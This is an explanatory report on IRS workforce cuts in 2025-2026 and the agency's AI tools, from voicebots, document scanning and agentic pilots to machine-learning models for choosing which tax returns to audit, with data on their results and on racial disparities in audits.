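Turnover was highest among senior leaders. The IRS lost 142 members, or about 46 percent, of its Senior Executive Service, the career managers just below political appointees. Seven people served as commissioner or acting commissioner during 2025.

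### Hiring for the 2026 filing season

The IRS tried to refill some jobs before the 2026 filing season but missed its targets. In June 2025, National Taxpayer Advocate Erin Collins warned that the agency had not begun key preparations, including hiring and training, PBS reported in *Watchdog warns Trump’s budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season*. Accounts Management, the part of Taxpayer Services that answers calls and letters, received permission to hire only in August, about four months later than the year before. By the end of December, it had brought in about 2,300 of an approved 3,500 people. Submission Processing, which handles returns, had brought in 50 of an approved 2,200.

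Tengesdal attributes the delays partly to a new approval process. The IRS's chief executive and the Treasury both had to approve each vacancy before the IRS could advertise it, and each chosen candidate before it could make an offer. The shutdown also prevented Submission Processing from holding in-person hiring events. Its managers said training took 60 to 80 days, so people who arrived in January might not be ready before the season ended. Accounts Management shortened its training and taught new staff only to direct calls and answer basic questions about refunds.

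The hiring total overstates how many workers the IRS gained. TIGTA counted 2,287 hires in Taxpayer Services between September 2025 and January 10, 2026, but only about 1,700 came from outside the IRS. The other 590 already worked there and had changed jobs.

To cover the gap, the IRS reassigned 1,173 employees from other units to Taxpayer Services on February 22, 2026, without their consent. They included IT and human resources staff, according to Government Executive, and their new work was answering taxpayers' inquiries and processing returns. The assignments were due to end on June 13, after 120 days, but the IRS extended most of them by another 120, into October. More than half of the employees held grades 13 to 15 on the federal pay scale, which often means senior or highly specialized work. Contact representatives are typically between grades 5 and 9. The reassigned staff kept their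 pay, so the IRS was paying specialists' salaries for entry-level work while the employees' usual jobs went uncovered.

The reassignments do not change the agency's headcount, and TIGTA's January staffing figures do not reflect them. TIGTA later found that the missed hiring goals had affected service, according to *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season* (Newhouse, 2026). TIGTA also found other causes for the growing backlogs, including unfinished computer programming.

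Hiring picked up during 2026 but did not rebuild the workforce. Heckman reported in October that the IRS had made more than 4,000 hires that year, while its headcount was mostly unchanged. If both are right, employees must have left about as fast as the agency hired. Some of the hires may also have been seasonal staff who left after the filing season, or existing employees who changed jobs, as in the previous autumn.

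### The dispute over what Congress heard

Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told senators that 2026 had been the "most successful filing season in IRS history" and had proved that the agency could have "less people and better results". CFO Brew's *The IRS leaned on senior employees during critical staffing shortages* contrasted those remarks with TIGTA's June report on the reassignments. The IRS had told TIGTA that it moved the 1,173 employees to deal with critical staffing shortages and possible backlogs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a claim that the smaller workforce was sufficient, at least in Taxpayer Services.

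In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was leading 13 senators in an investigation of whether Bisignano had misled Congress about staffing, as Atkinson (2026) reported in *Warren, Dems investigate whether IRS CEO misled Congress*. No public reply from him to the senators appears to be available as of early December 2026. A month after the investigation became public, an IRS spokesperson told Rogelberg that the agency had delivered a "historic, successful" filing season "contrary to claims from critics" and that Bisignano was committed to keeping the right workforce. This defense of the season's results does not settle whether his statements about staffing were accurate.

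### The case for a smaller IRS

The administration argues that the IRS can do its work with fewer people and less money. The filing season gives this some support. The National Taxpayer Advocate had warned of trouble but concluded that the agency performed better than expected in most respects. In April, Bisignano told the Senate Finance Committee that the IRS had cut $2 billion from its IT budget without disrupting operations. But he attributed those savings to renegotiating, reducing or ending contracts, so they are weak evidence of how many employees the agency needs.

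A better argument is that the cuts largely reversed a recent expansion. The IRS grew by almost 19,000 people between October 2021 and October 2024, after Congress gave it extra money through the Inflation Reduction Act. By October 2025 it was back to almost exactly its 2021 size. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TIGTA described the agency's headcount as "consistent with historical staffing".

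The IRS had about as many employees in October 2025 as in October 2021, but its current workforce of 74,000 is about 9 percent smaller than in October 2021. The mix of jobs had also changed by October 2025. Accounts Management had 12 percent more employees than four years earlier, while Submission Processing had 17 percent fewer.

Douglas O'Donnell, who was acting commissioner until February 2025, told Rogelberg that the IRS had neglected modernization under several administrations. He accepted the long-standing aim of eventually using technology to shrink the workforce, but argued that having fewer workers set that effort back at first. The IRS still needs people to build and test new systems while others keep the old ones running.

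TIGTA cautioned that the cuts "occurred rapidly and resulted in the departure of many experienced employees". Almost 40 percent of those who left had more than 11 years of service, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026). The IRS lost 40 percent of its employees aged 55 or older, but also 43 percent of those under 25, who might eventually have replaced them. It invited 1,262 employees on deferred resignation to return, but only 422 had done so by January 2026.

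## What do the IRS's AI tools do?

According to GAO, in June 2025 the IRS was operating 71 percent of its 24 AI tools for taxpayer service, 42 percent of its 43 tools for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 24 percent of its 59 tools for internal efficiency. Internal efficiency, the area closest to saving staff time, therefore had the fewest tools in operation despite having the most projects.

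An AI tool that takes over a task can replace an employee who has left. One that speeds up a task helps only if someone is still there to use it, and one that does something new saves no existing labor.

### Voicebots and chatbots

Taxpayers are most likely to encounter the IRS's AI on the telephone. A voicebot responds to callers' spoken questions, and a chatbot responds to typed ones. Taxpayers can use them to ask about their accounts, refunds, balances due and payment plans, according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The tools are meant to leave employees more time for complicated questions.

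GAO counted 13 taxpayer-facing chatbots, and the IRS had only 24 taxpayer service tools of all kinds. The National Taxpayers Union described 32 entries in GAO's spreadsheet as taxpayer-facing chatbots, which therefore can't be right.

The IRS recorded over 5 million sessions with the bots in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. Most of those sessions probably did not settle the taxpayer's question. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) shows that automation answered only 4.5 million calls in the 2025 season. Part of the growth in sessions may come from the IRS's move to a new phone system that counts automated answers differently.

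In the 2026 filing season, according to GAO, automation answered 4.8 million calls, or 41 percent of all the calls that the IRS answered, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Voicebots handled nearly all of the automated calls, and recorded messages handled the rest. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* reports that voicebots completed only 17 percent of the calls they received. Most of the other callers transferred to an employee or disconnected. Both figures can be correct, because GAO's 41 percent is a share of answered calls and the Advocate's 17 percent is a share of all calls that reached a voicebot.

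Between January and August 2025, about half of taxpayers rated the voicebot on the IRS's refund status line as not helpful, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Bots also set up 39,759 payment plans in fiscal year 2025, which was 68 percent more than the year before but only about 1 percent of the 3.2 million plans the IRS agreed with taxpayers.

When a voicebot completes a simple call, it does work an employee would otherwise have done. On other calls, it only adds a step before the taxpayer reaches an employee or gives up.

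### Identity checks and clearer letters

The IRS relies on a private company, ID.me, to verify people who want to use its online accounts. The applicant submits an identity document, and a machine-learning model checks it for signs of forgery. ID.me also uses biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features. In June 2025, GAO recommended that the IRS record ID.me's AI in its internal inventory, and the IRS then added two entries.

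These checks were already in use, and they mostly do work that IRS employees did not do before. Taxpayers logged in to individual online accounts about 155 million times between October 2025 and April 2026, and employees probably could not have controlled access on that scale. The checks may still save labor indirectly, since a taxpayer who can see a balance online has less reason to call.

Another tool, Taxpayer Notice Modernization, rewrites the complex tax language in the IRS's letters to taxpayers in plainer words. An IRS official checks the new version for accuracy before it is sent. The tool speeds up the writing, and the IRS hopes that clearer letters will lead to fewer mistakes and questions. It was active in June 2025 but may still have been in development. The IRS also has AI for analyzing transcripts of calls between taxpayers and employees, which could reveal patterns that supervisors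 wouldn't have time to find by listening.

### Tools for employees

The number of efficiency tools grew from three in 2017 to 23 in 2023 and 59 in 2025. GAO divided them into seven areas. The table's last column is an inference from GAO's descriptions, because GAO did not classify the tools by their effect on employees' work.

| Area | In development | In operation | Example | Likely effect on work |
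|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 15 | 3 | Summarizing online meetings | Speeds up staff |
| Employee chatbots | 6 | 3 | Answering questions about IT or benefits | Replaces some help desk answers |
| Data insights | 6 | 3 | Predicting how many employees will leave | Adds analysis |
| IT modernization | 6 | 1 | Translating old software | Speeds up programmers |
| IT security | 5 | 3 | Flagging unusual activity in IRS systems | Adds monitoring |
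| Digitalization | 4 | 0 | Extracting data from scanned forms | Replaces typing |
| Workload prioritization | 3 | 1 | Finding returns at high risk of errors | Speeds up sorting |

Most of these tools leave the final step to an employee. For example, two security tools look for suspicious behavior by users of IRS computer systems, and officials then decide whether to investigate. The procurement office has a tool that checks contract records against policy. Another office was developing one to help staff review résumés and find qualified applicants.

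The employee chatbots work much like the public ones. The Internal Revenue Manual Research Aid answers employees' questions from the agency's large collection of internal rules, so they don't have to search the manual or ask a colleague. The criminal investigation unit has a chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions to its staff. By January 2026 the IRS had deployed at least one tool that answers employees' questions, FedScoop reported.

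The IT help desk uses generative AI to handle employees' requests. The National Taxpayers Union describes a pilot that summarized incidents, wrote notes and drafted articles explaining how to solve common problems. The January list includes a deployed tool for help desk tickets, which may be a later stage of the same project. The AI saves technicians some writing, but they still have to fix any problem that an employee can't solve by reading an article.

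At least 16 of the 61 IRS entries in the January list involved IT. The deployed tools also included a machine-learning model that processes Form 990-N, a short annual notice from small tax-exempt organizations. The model probably takes over some clerical work, but its description in the list is too short to show how much.

### Old software and artificial tax records

Some of the IRS's main systems are very old. The Business Master File, which holds business taxpayers' accounts, uses a 60-year-old programming language. Several AI tools describe what the old code does and draft a replacement in a modern language. The National Taxpayers Union names one that combines IBM and Amazon products with Meta's AI model Llama.

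These tools help programmers work faster. The IRS expected them to speed up its modernization by up to several years and to reduce its need for people who know the old programming languages. But programmers must still test each draft translation to make sure it calculates taxes and penalties exactly as the old software did. In June 2025, only one of the seven IT modernization tools was in operation, and by September the IRS had retired two similar translation tools.

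By January 2026, the IRS was using a "synthetic data engine" to help test software. The engine generates artificial tax records that testers can run through the agency's processing systems, which can reduce the need to use real taxpayers' information. It can also simulate fraud, so the IRS can test its defenses before a criminal uses the same scheme. The engine probably replaces some of the work of preparing test cases by hand, and it makes larger tests possible. The IRS had also deployed a code assistant that helps people write automated software tests faster.

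### Fraud and criminal investigation

Many of the 43 compliance tools score tax returns or suggest which ones to audit. Others help with open cases or look for fraud. One deployed tool compares the results of several machine-learning models and flags possible fraud, which an employee then reviews. The IRS could not read every return this closely by hand, so the tool mostly does work that employees weren't doing before. It also gives employees cases to examine, which can increase the demand for staff.

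PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* describes tools that come closer to saving labor because they speed up specialists' work, though the specialists still make the decisions. Criminal investigators use software, some of it from the data analysis company Palantir, to work through suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the government about transactions that may involve crime. This previously took an agent many hours per case. Revenue agents can use generative AI to draft audit reports and requests for documents, which they then review and finish.

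### How the Zero Paper Initiative works

The Zero Paper Initiative is probably the IRS's most expensive attempt to replace clerical work with technology. TIGTA's *An Assessment of the IRS's Implementation of the Zero Paper Initiative* (2026) reports that the IRS receives about 90 million pieces of mail a year and spends more than $600 million processing them. The mail includes 33 million tax returns, 35 million letters and other non-tax documents, and 16 million information returns, on which banks and others report payments they have made.

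Paper returns cost far more to process than electronic ones. In the 2025 filing season, 6 percent of individual returns came on paper, but they accounted for 72 percent of processing costs, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026). IRS employees have traditionally typed the figures from paper returns into a computer. The paperless processing initiative encourages more people to file electronically and pays contractors to turn the remaining paper into data.

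A paper return goes through these steps:

1. IRS employees open the mail, sort it into batches and ship it to a contractor.
2. The contractor's employees prepare the pages and scan them.
3. Software extracts the data and arranges them in a format that the IRS has specified for each form.
4. The contractor's employees compare the data with the scanned pages and correct mistakes.
5. The contractor sends the data to the IRS's electronic filing system, which processes them like any other electronic return.
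6. IRS employees resolve remaining errors and returns that do not post correctly to a taxpayer's account.

GAO counts software that extracts data from scanned tax forms as AI. The software replaces typing, but people still have to prepare, scan and check the returns, and some of the IRS's saving comes from moving that work to contractors. The first Zero Paper contractor estimated it would need about 600 people for this work at the contracted volume.

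The IRS's own scanning of old gift tax returns shows how much the work depends on staff. Its employees scanned about 901,000 pages in one week in early April 2025, but about 82,000 in the first week of July, just after many return processing employees had left through deferred resignation.

The IRS eventually wants taxpayers to mail their documents directly to the contractors, which would remove more work from its mailrooms. As of May 2026, it had not set a date.

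### Why the 2026 goal was unattainable

The IRS had been trying to scan paper returns for years before the initiative began. In pilots between February 2023 and December 2024, contractors digitized 3.8 million of the 53.3 million paper copies the IRS received of three major forms: the individual income tax return (Form 1040) and two employment tax returns (Forms 940 and 941). TIGTA concluded that the pilots proved the method worked, although they covered only 7 percent of these forms.

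The agency then promised to process all paper returns digitally by the 2025 filing season, and later limited the promise to those three forms. In July 2023 it decided to build its own system because outside scanning seemed expensive. The project was not approved until May 2024, and the IRS had to cancel the first contract because of concerns about the contractor. The IRS had spent nearly $61 million on the system, which never scanned a return, and was preparing to test it when the order to stop came in April 2025.

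Its replacement also began with contract trouble. The IRS awarded two Zero Paper contracts that April, worth $142 million and $18 million. In May it canceled the smaller one over concerns that the agency had not used competitive bidding, and it turned the larger one into a temporary arrangement. In September it awarded four five-year contracts worth up to about $2.3 billion. A Treasury announcement republished by Compliance Alliance names one of the contractors as Iron Mountain, a company best known for storing records.

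The contractors had about five months to prepare for the 2026 filing season. They had to write and test software, find storage space and hire people who could pass an IRS background check. The checks took an estimated four to five weeks, and many applicants could not wait that long for a job. By mid-December the IRS had cleared 1,088 of the 1,402 people the contractors had put forward. TIGTA had warned that the IRS office responsible for clearances might struggle because it had lost 28 percent of its staff.

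The IRS had planned to have contractors scan 26 forms, which made up about 90 percent of expected paper tax forms. It cut the list to Forms 940, 941 and 1040, which made up about 42 percent, because of doubts about the contractors' readiness. When the season opened on January 26, 2026, only one of the four contractors could handle Form 1040.

Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, attributed the delays that made the 2026 goal "unattainable" partly to "overwhelmed" vendors, FedScoop reported. She also criticized "onerous regulations that slow progress" in government purchasing.

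### Scanning during the 2026 filing season

The contractors scanned far more than that start suggested, partly because the IRS's own equipment was not ready. For the first six weeks of 2026, the system that employees use to enter individual paper returns could not process the new year's returns. The IRS's scanning system for business returns could not process them at any point in the season. Officials told GAO that the loss of experienced IT purchasing staff had delayed the system updates.

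The IRS responded by sending the contractors about 3.7 million business returns, up from 443,000 the year before, and the contractors scanned nearly all of them. They were slower with individual returns. TIGTA (2026) found that they had scanned just over 76,000 by February 28. The total reached 751,000 by the end of the season. The business and individual returns together equal about half of the 8.9 million paper returns the IRS received.

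The Advocate's forecast was therefore right for individual returns, but business returns came much closer to paperless processing than expected. Even with scanning, the average time to process a paper Form 941 rose from 45 days in 2025 to 72 days in 2026. The IRS's public count of electronically filed returns can also be confusing because it includes the 751,000 scanned individual returns, which GAO moved back to the paper total.

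TIGTA could not determine whether scanning was cheaper than the IRS's traditional process. From May to December 2025, contractors scanned 2.2 million forms for about $9 million, or roughly $4 each. The IRS estimated that its traditional process cost $2.75 for a Form 940, $3.41 for a Form 941 and $9.85 for a Form 1040. These figures are hard to compare because the IRS's estimates include fixing errors, which it still has to do for scanned returns, and the contractors' later invoices did not show the cost of each form.

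It is also hard to tell whether the initiative is on schedule, because TIGTA found that the IRS had set no key dates or volume targets. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #2*, a chapter on the agency's paper processes, recommended measuring weekly scanning against the busiest periods and tracking error rates, total processing time and the speed of refunds. Much of the paper arrives in a few months, so an average could hide a backlog.

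Letters and information returns were still at the testing stage in early 2026. The IRS expected to start sending some to contractors after the filing season, but had no firm plan. The initiative also depends on Inflation Reduction Act funding, which Congress has cut several times. In July, TIGTA's *Management Alert* (2026) reported physical security weaknesses at two contractor sites. FedScoop wrote that TIGTA had also found software vulnerabilities and unauthorized programs there.

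### The two agentic tools in the January list

Neither of the two agentic tools was in use in January 2026. One would route mail after it is scanned. A letter might concern an audit, a payment or a stolen identity, and someone has to send it to the right office or computer system. The IRS has identified about 8,000 kinds of correspondence that contractors could scan.

According to the inventory, the tool could either decide where each document should go as it arrives or generate "routing logic dictionaries", which appear to be sets of rules that other software would apply. The first approach could adapt more easily to unfamiliar letters, while the second would let employees check the rules before the software applies them. Either would replace some sorting by employees. Contractors had not yet begun regularly scanning the letters the tool would sort.

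The other agentic tool, the "IRS IaaP Accelerator", would check the code that sets up the IRS's cloud computing. This code specifies, for example, which servers to create and who may use them, so a mistake can leave a system open to attackers. The tool would look for violations of security rules and for systems that no longer match their approved settings.

It would do this by examining the same code in several assigned roles, or "personas", including an architect, an engineer, a product manager and a security specialist. The tool would then combine its findings with data from the running systems and write an account for employees to review. The IRS says that people would remain accountable at every level, although under the entry, the tool could also make some decisions itself, within set limits.

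The accelerator would mainly help engineers and security staff work faster, and it might replace some routine checks. It could also check code more often than employees have time to.

### Other AI agents at the IRS

The January list may not include every AI agent at the IRS. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported in November that the agency was already deploying them to help overworked staff handle requests faster. Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior technology lawyer in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel, initially resisted AI but told Axios that it "would be negligence" not to use it now. Fitzpatrick wanted the office to be able to compete with large law firms.

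The public list showed both of its agentic tools as not yet deployed, so it is unclear how these agents fit with it. The IRS may have classified them as another kind of AI, reported them as part of a commercial product or withheld them from the list. It may also have used "deploy" more loosely than OMB does.

The IRS has begun testing agentic AI on fraud cases. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reported on the pilot in November, about six weeks after Heckman described the agency chief's push for an "AI-first IRS". Machine-learning models already pick out unusual returns, and the IRS compares them with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. The new tool would handle the paperwork that follows.

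When the IRS questions a return, the taxpayer may send back many pages of letters and documents. The AI agent would read the reply, summarize it and assemble the case, then pass it to an employee when someone has to make a decision. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's work on return integrity, called these steps "rote" and said that people would always make the judgments.

This tool would replace part of an employee's job and speed up the rest. The IRS might want it because related work is slow. In fiscal year 2026 the agency took an average of 600 days to close cases in its program for victims of identity theft, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The more often employees have to check the tool's summaries against the original documents, the less time it will save. Clifford said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas once it proved successful, but had no date for putting it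 into use.

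## How does AI help choose which tax returns to audit?

The IRS audits well under 1 percent of tax returns (Money, 2026), so it matters a great deal which ones it picks. An audit that doesn't change the tax owed, which tax officials call a no-change audit, takes up an auditor's time, brings in no additional tax and burdens a taxpayer who may have reported everything correctly. In February 2024 the IRS commissioner told Congress that AI could reduce the number of these audits.

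In most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance, software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation, according to GAO. As Money describes it, a diagram in GAO's report shows three steps:

1. The IRS trains a model on the results of past audits.
2. The model gives each new return a risk score.
3. An official reviews the result and decides whether to audit.

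GAO found two tools that act without a person's review. Both deal with identity theft, and neither opens an audit. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk. The other pauses suspicious refunds, and an employee later decides whether to release them. Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from 2023 to 2025 and now advises an AI tax preparation service, told Money that AI helps IRS employees the way a chess computer would help a human player.

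Some of the IRS's best-documented audit models skip the first step in the diagram. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers three projects whose models learn from the current year's returns instead of past audits. Models of this kind for individual and corporate returns estimate each line from the other lines and compare the estimate with what the taxpayer reported. A larger gap produces a higher risk score. For example, a small business might score highly if it reports travel costs far above those of similar businesses.

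This method can detect new kinds of error before any auditor has seen them. But it can also flag unusual returns that are correct, and it can miss common errors because the model calculates expected amounts from returns that contain those same errors. Only an audit can show whether a high-scoring return contains an error.

### Older formulas and random audits

The IRS has scored returns by computer since 1969, when it introduced a formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). The formula combines items on a return into one number, and a higher number means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. IRS managers do not consider DIF to be AI, but TIGTA points out that it is a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. DIF supplied about 29 percent of the field audits that the IRS's small business division closed in fiscal year 2023.

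Other audits start in many ways. Money reported that an IRS document obtained by the trade publication Tax Notes mentions more than 100 systems and 700 methods for finding cases for audit, collection or investigation. The IRS paid Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for choosing cases, but it is unclear whether the agency will go beyond the test.

DIF gets its known answers from the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, as Elzayn, Smith and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). Because this takes so much work, research audits made up only about 2 percent of audited returns for tax year 2014. The rest were operational audits, which the IRS opens because it suspects a problem or wants to check a particular claim.

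A model trained only on operational audits can be misleading because the IRS knows the true result only for returns it chose to examine. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If auditors have mostly examined restaurants, the model has little evidence about landlords and may rate them as safe. The IRS may then leave landlords alone, so the next year's data will again include few of them and won't show whether they cheat more than restaurant owners.

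The recorded results can also be wrong. The IRS conducts about 70 percent of its audits by mail, and if a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim. A model trained on these outcomes could learn to predict who fails to answer letters rather than who underpaid.

Random audits avoid the selection problem, but they take auditors away from more suspicious returns. The IRS has tried to reduce this drawback with AI. The Treasury Department's public May 2023 list included a redesign of the National Research Program that would use machine learning to measure compliance at "a lower opportunity cost" and to help develop and validate selection models. In 2024, GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the models in a pilot that chose research audits, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. GAO also found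 that, by 2025, two other IRS units were using an AI tool developed for choosing research audits to pick returns by risk. The IRS had put all three uses in one inventory entry, and GAO objected that each could carry its own risks.

A formula built on good training data can still perform poorly in practice. An older TIGTA report found that, in most categories, individual returns with the highest DIF scores did not lead to higher tax assessments than lower-scoring returns. The IRS disagreed with the report's recommendations and said its random audits supported the formula.

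### An invented example: 100 audits, then 70

As a made-up example, suppose the IRS scores 1,000 returns, and 200 of them each contain an error worth $10,000 in tax. Auditors always find the error when they examine one of those 200. The IRS can carry out 100 audits at first, but only 70 after it loses staff.

| How the IRS picks returns | 100 audits | 70 audits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 errors, $200,000 | 14 errors, $140,000 |
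| Older formula | 50 errors, $500,000 | 38 errors, $380,000 |
| Better AI model | 65 errors, $650,000 | 49 errors, $490,000 |
| Perfect ranking | 100 errors, $1,000,000 | 70 errors, $700,000 |

With the older formula, cutting 30 audits loses $120,000. Revenue falls by 24 percent, less than the 30 percent cut in audits, because the IRS drops the lowest-ranked returns first. If the agency also adopts the better model, it recovers $490,000, almost as much as before the cut, and the no-change rate falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

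AI does not fully make up for the missing auditors. The better model would have recovered $650,000 with 100 audits, so the staff loss still costs $160,000 a year. To match the original $500,000 with 70 audits, a model would have to find errors in just over 71 percent of the returns it picked, and even a perfect ranking could find no more than 70 errors.

The example also leaves out deterrence. TIGTA cites research showing that audits encourage other taxpayers to comply. If people notice that the IRS is auditing less, a better ranking may not make up for the lost deterrence.

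The no-change rate can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the size of errors. If another model picked 100 returns and only 30 had errors, but those errors averaged $25,000 each, the IRS would recover $750,000 with a no-change rate of 70 percent. In an IRS pilot, one AI model was expected to bring in more tax per hour of auditing than the existing method but also to lead to more no-change audits, and managers had not decided whether to deploy it.

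### TIGTA's 2025 audit of the models

TIGTA published its audit of AI case selection in May 2025, after work that ran from September 2023 to January 2025. It set out to determine how effective the models were at choosing returns and issues to audit. The auditors interviewed managers, reviewed pilot results and contracts, and analyzed no-change rates by type of return. They did not run the models themselves. The three projects contained four models:

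| Model | Returns | What it produces | How the IRS tested it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1040 classification | Individual returns already picked by DIF | Three issues for the auditor to examine | Controlled trial against human reviewers | Deployed |
| Form 1040 selection | Individual returns | One risk score per return | Pilot | Not deployed |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets | Scores for each line and the whole return | Past audit results, without a randomized trial | Deployed in March 2021 |
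| Large Partnership Compliance | The largest partnerships | Risk assessment that also draws on experts' knowledge | Performance tests, without a pilot | Approved in April 2023 |

The IRS used DIF, not the deployed AI model, to select individual returns for audit. The model then suggested three things to examine in each return, and the auditor could ignore them or add others.

That model did save labor. Employees had previously read each return to decide which issues to audit, and they reached different conclusions about the same returns. Automating the task let the IRS move 14 people to auditing, which it estimated could add about $26 million a year in tax assessments if they carried out more audits. Those 14 people are few compared with the thousands of revenue agents who left in 2025.

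The corporate model was used more narrowly, to find returns for new auditors to train on. It replaced a scoring system under which nearly half of the audits closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 had led to no change in the return. Employees review the returns the model flags but do not see its scores, which should make them less likely to defer to it. The IRS had no specific data on how the audits turned out, so it could not show that the new model was better than the old system.

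TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for not always feeding audit results back into its models. This was partly because of timing. For tax year 2021, the first audits of individual returns would have begun in October 2022, and the IRS last ran the issue-picking model in February 2023, before most of those audits had finished. Audits of large businesses usually take more than a year.

The IRS could still use the results to improve later versions. TIGTA suggested dropping issues that repeatedly proved unproductive and adding those that auditors had identified on their own. It also suggested comparing the model's choices with the auditors' to find out why they differed. In its manual, the IRS already instructs headquarters staff to use audit results to improve case selection in other areas, including audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers.

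TIGTA made three recommendations:

- **Audit results:** Use them to monitor and refine the models.
- **Combined models:** Use several algorithms together where appropriate, since their joint prediction may be more accurate than any single one.
- **Measurement:** Set metrics to check that the models deliver the expected benefits, and correct any drift, which occurs when the patterns that a model learned stop matching new returns.

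The IRS agreed to all three recommendations. It said it had already tested combined models and adopted them where appropriate. It committed to the other two, subject to staffing constraints and new Treasury guidance on AI. An undated federal web page lists TIGTA's recommendations from this audit as open.

### Early results for the largest partnerships

The partnership model is the only one of the four with published audit results from actual use, and they are poor so far. A partnership passes its profits and losses to its partners, who may themselves be partnerships, so income can be very hard to trace. The share of partnership audits that led to no change in the return rose from 44 percent for tax year 2014 to 47 percent for 2021, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026).

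The AI model analyzed 282,884 partnership returns for tax year 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. The IRS sent 150 of those to employees for closer review and selected 78 for audit. It then added related partnerships, for a total of 82. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 cases, 33 of them (92 percent) with no change to the return. The other three either led to an adjustment or closed without an audit, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration redacted how many did each.

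The final no-change rate will probably be lower. IRS managers had told TIGTA during its earlier audit that no-change audits tend to close sooner than those that find errors, and 46 of the 82 cases were still unfinished. Even if all 46 led to adjustments, the no-change rate would be about 40 percent, not far below the 47 percent for all partnerships. To clearly beat that 47 percent, nearly all of the remaining audits would have to lead to adjustments.

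Auditors may miss an error, so a no-change result does not prove that the model chose badly. One study that the IRS took part in found that audits of complex partnerships returned $20 for every dollar spent, so a few large adjustments could still make the program worthwhile. TIGTA called the results preliminary but concluded that the IRS might need to refine its models further.

From the start, the IRS lacked the staff to review and audit more returns, which is partly why it ran the model only once. The single run automatically excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023, so partnerships whose tax year ends at an unusual time could escape the check. The IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

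In a separate project, the IRS found more suspicious returns than it could audit. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It received no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of another 182. In April 2024 it decided not to audit any of them over the discrepancies, because it had too few staff and too little time before the legal deadline. The IRS had already identified these 345 returns as questionable, so a better ranking would have made little difference without more auditors. The program that audits partnerships then lost more than a fifth of its employees in the staff cuts of 2025.

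### Who gets audited depends on what the model predicts

An audit model also reflects a policy choice about which errors matter most. Elzayn and colleagues, including researchers from the IRS and the Treasury, showed how much that choice can affect different groups of taxpayers. They studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited 0.54 percent of all taxpayers.

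The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each person's name and neighborhood. They gave the result as a range because such estimates are imperfect. They also matched some of the tax records to data in which people had stated their own race, and this comparison supported the assumptions behind the range.

The researchers found no sign that the IRS deliberately selected people by race. Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, where Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Larger errors did not explain the gap, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who underreported similar amounts.

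To find the cause, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing returns, using nearly 72,000 random audits to avoid the selective labels problem. The simulated model selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants when it was set to find wrongly claimed credits, which was the stated aim of the IRS's main program for these audits. It selected them at lower rates when it was set to find the total tax underreported.

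Which returns a model ranks highest depends on what it predicts. One hypothetical taxpayer hides business income, which cuts the tax bill by $9,000 and produces $2,000 in undue credits. Another wrongly claims a child and receives $4,000 in credits. A model that predicts wrongly claimed credits ranks the second taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts total underpayment ranks the first higher. Among claimants of the credit, those who underreported the most were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules for claiming children.

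Elzayn and colleagues found that audits aimed at total underpayment would detect more noncompliance but cost more per audit, because checking business income takes more work than checking a claim for a child. The average audit of an Earned Income Tax Credit recipient takes five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. An agency with fewer auditors has a stronger reason to prefer cheaper audits, even if they find less noncompliance.

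The choice of target explained only part of the disparity. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that the data used to predict wrongly claimed credits, such as indicators of child custody, worked less well for some groups than others. Adjusting the model might reduce the disparity while still letting audits detect nearly as much money.

These estimates describe past audits, and there appears to be no newer figure that would show whether the gap has narrowed. Little is public about what the IRS has done since. GAO made 16 recommendations in three reports from 2023 and 2024, one of which covered fairness in audits of refundable credits. According to GAO, the IRS had implemented two of the 16 by December 2025, but GAO's count does not show whether either concerned fairness. The policy that the IRS (2026) adopted in February presumes that AI is high-impact if it influences audit selection.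 This could lead to more testing, but the policy does not specify which kind of error the IRS should pursue.

### Fewer auditors, less data

IRS officials told GAO that the staff cuts could gradually weaken the models. With fewer enforcement staff, the IRS conducts fewer audits, so it may lack the audit results it needs to train new models, or to retrain old ones when a new tax law changes how people fill in their returns. Weaker models would lead to more no-change audits, which would waste more of the remaining auditors' time.

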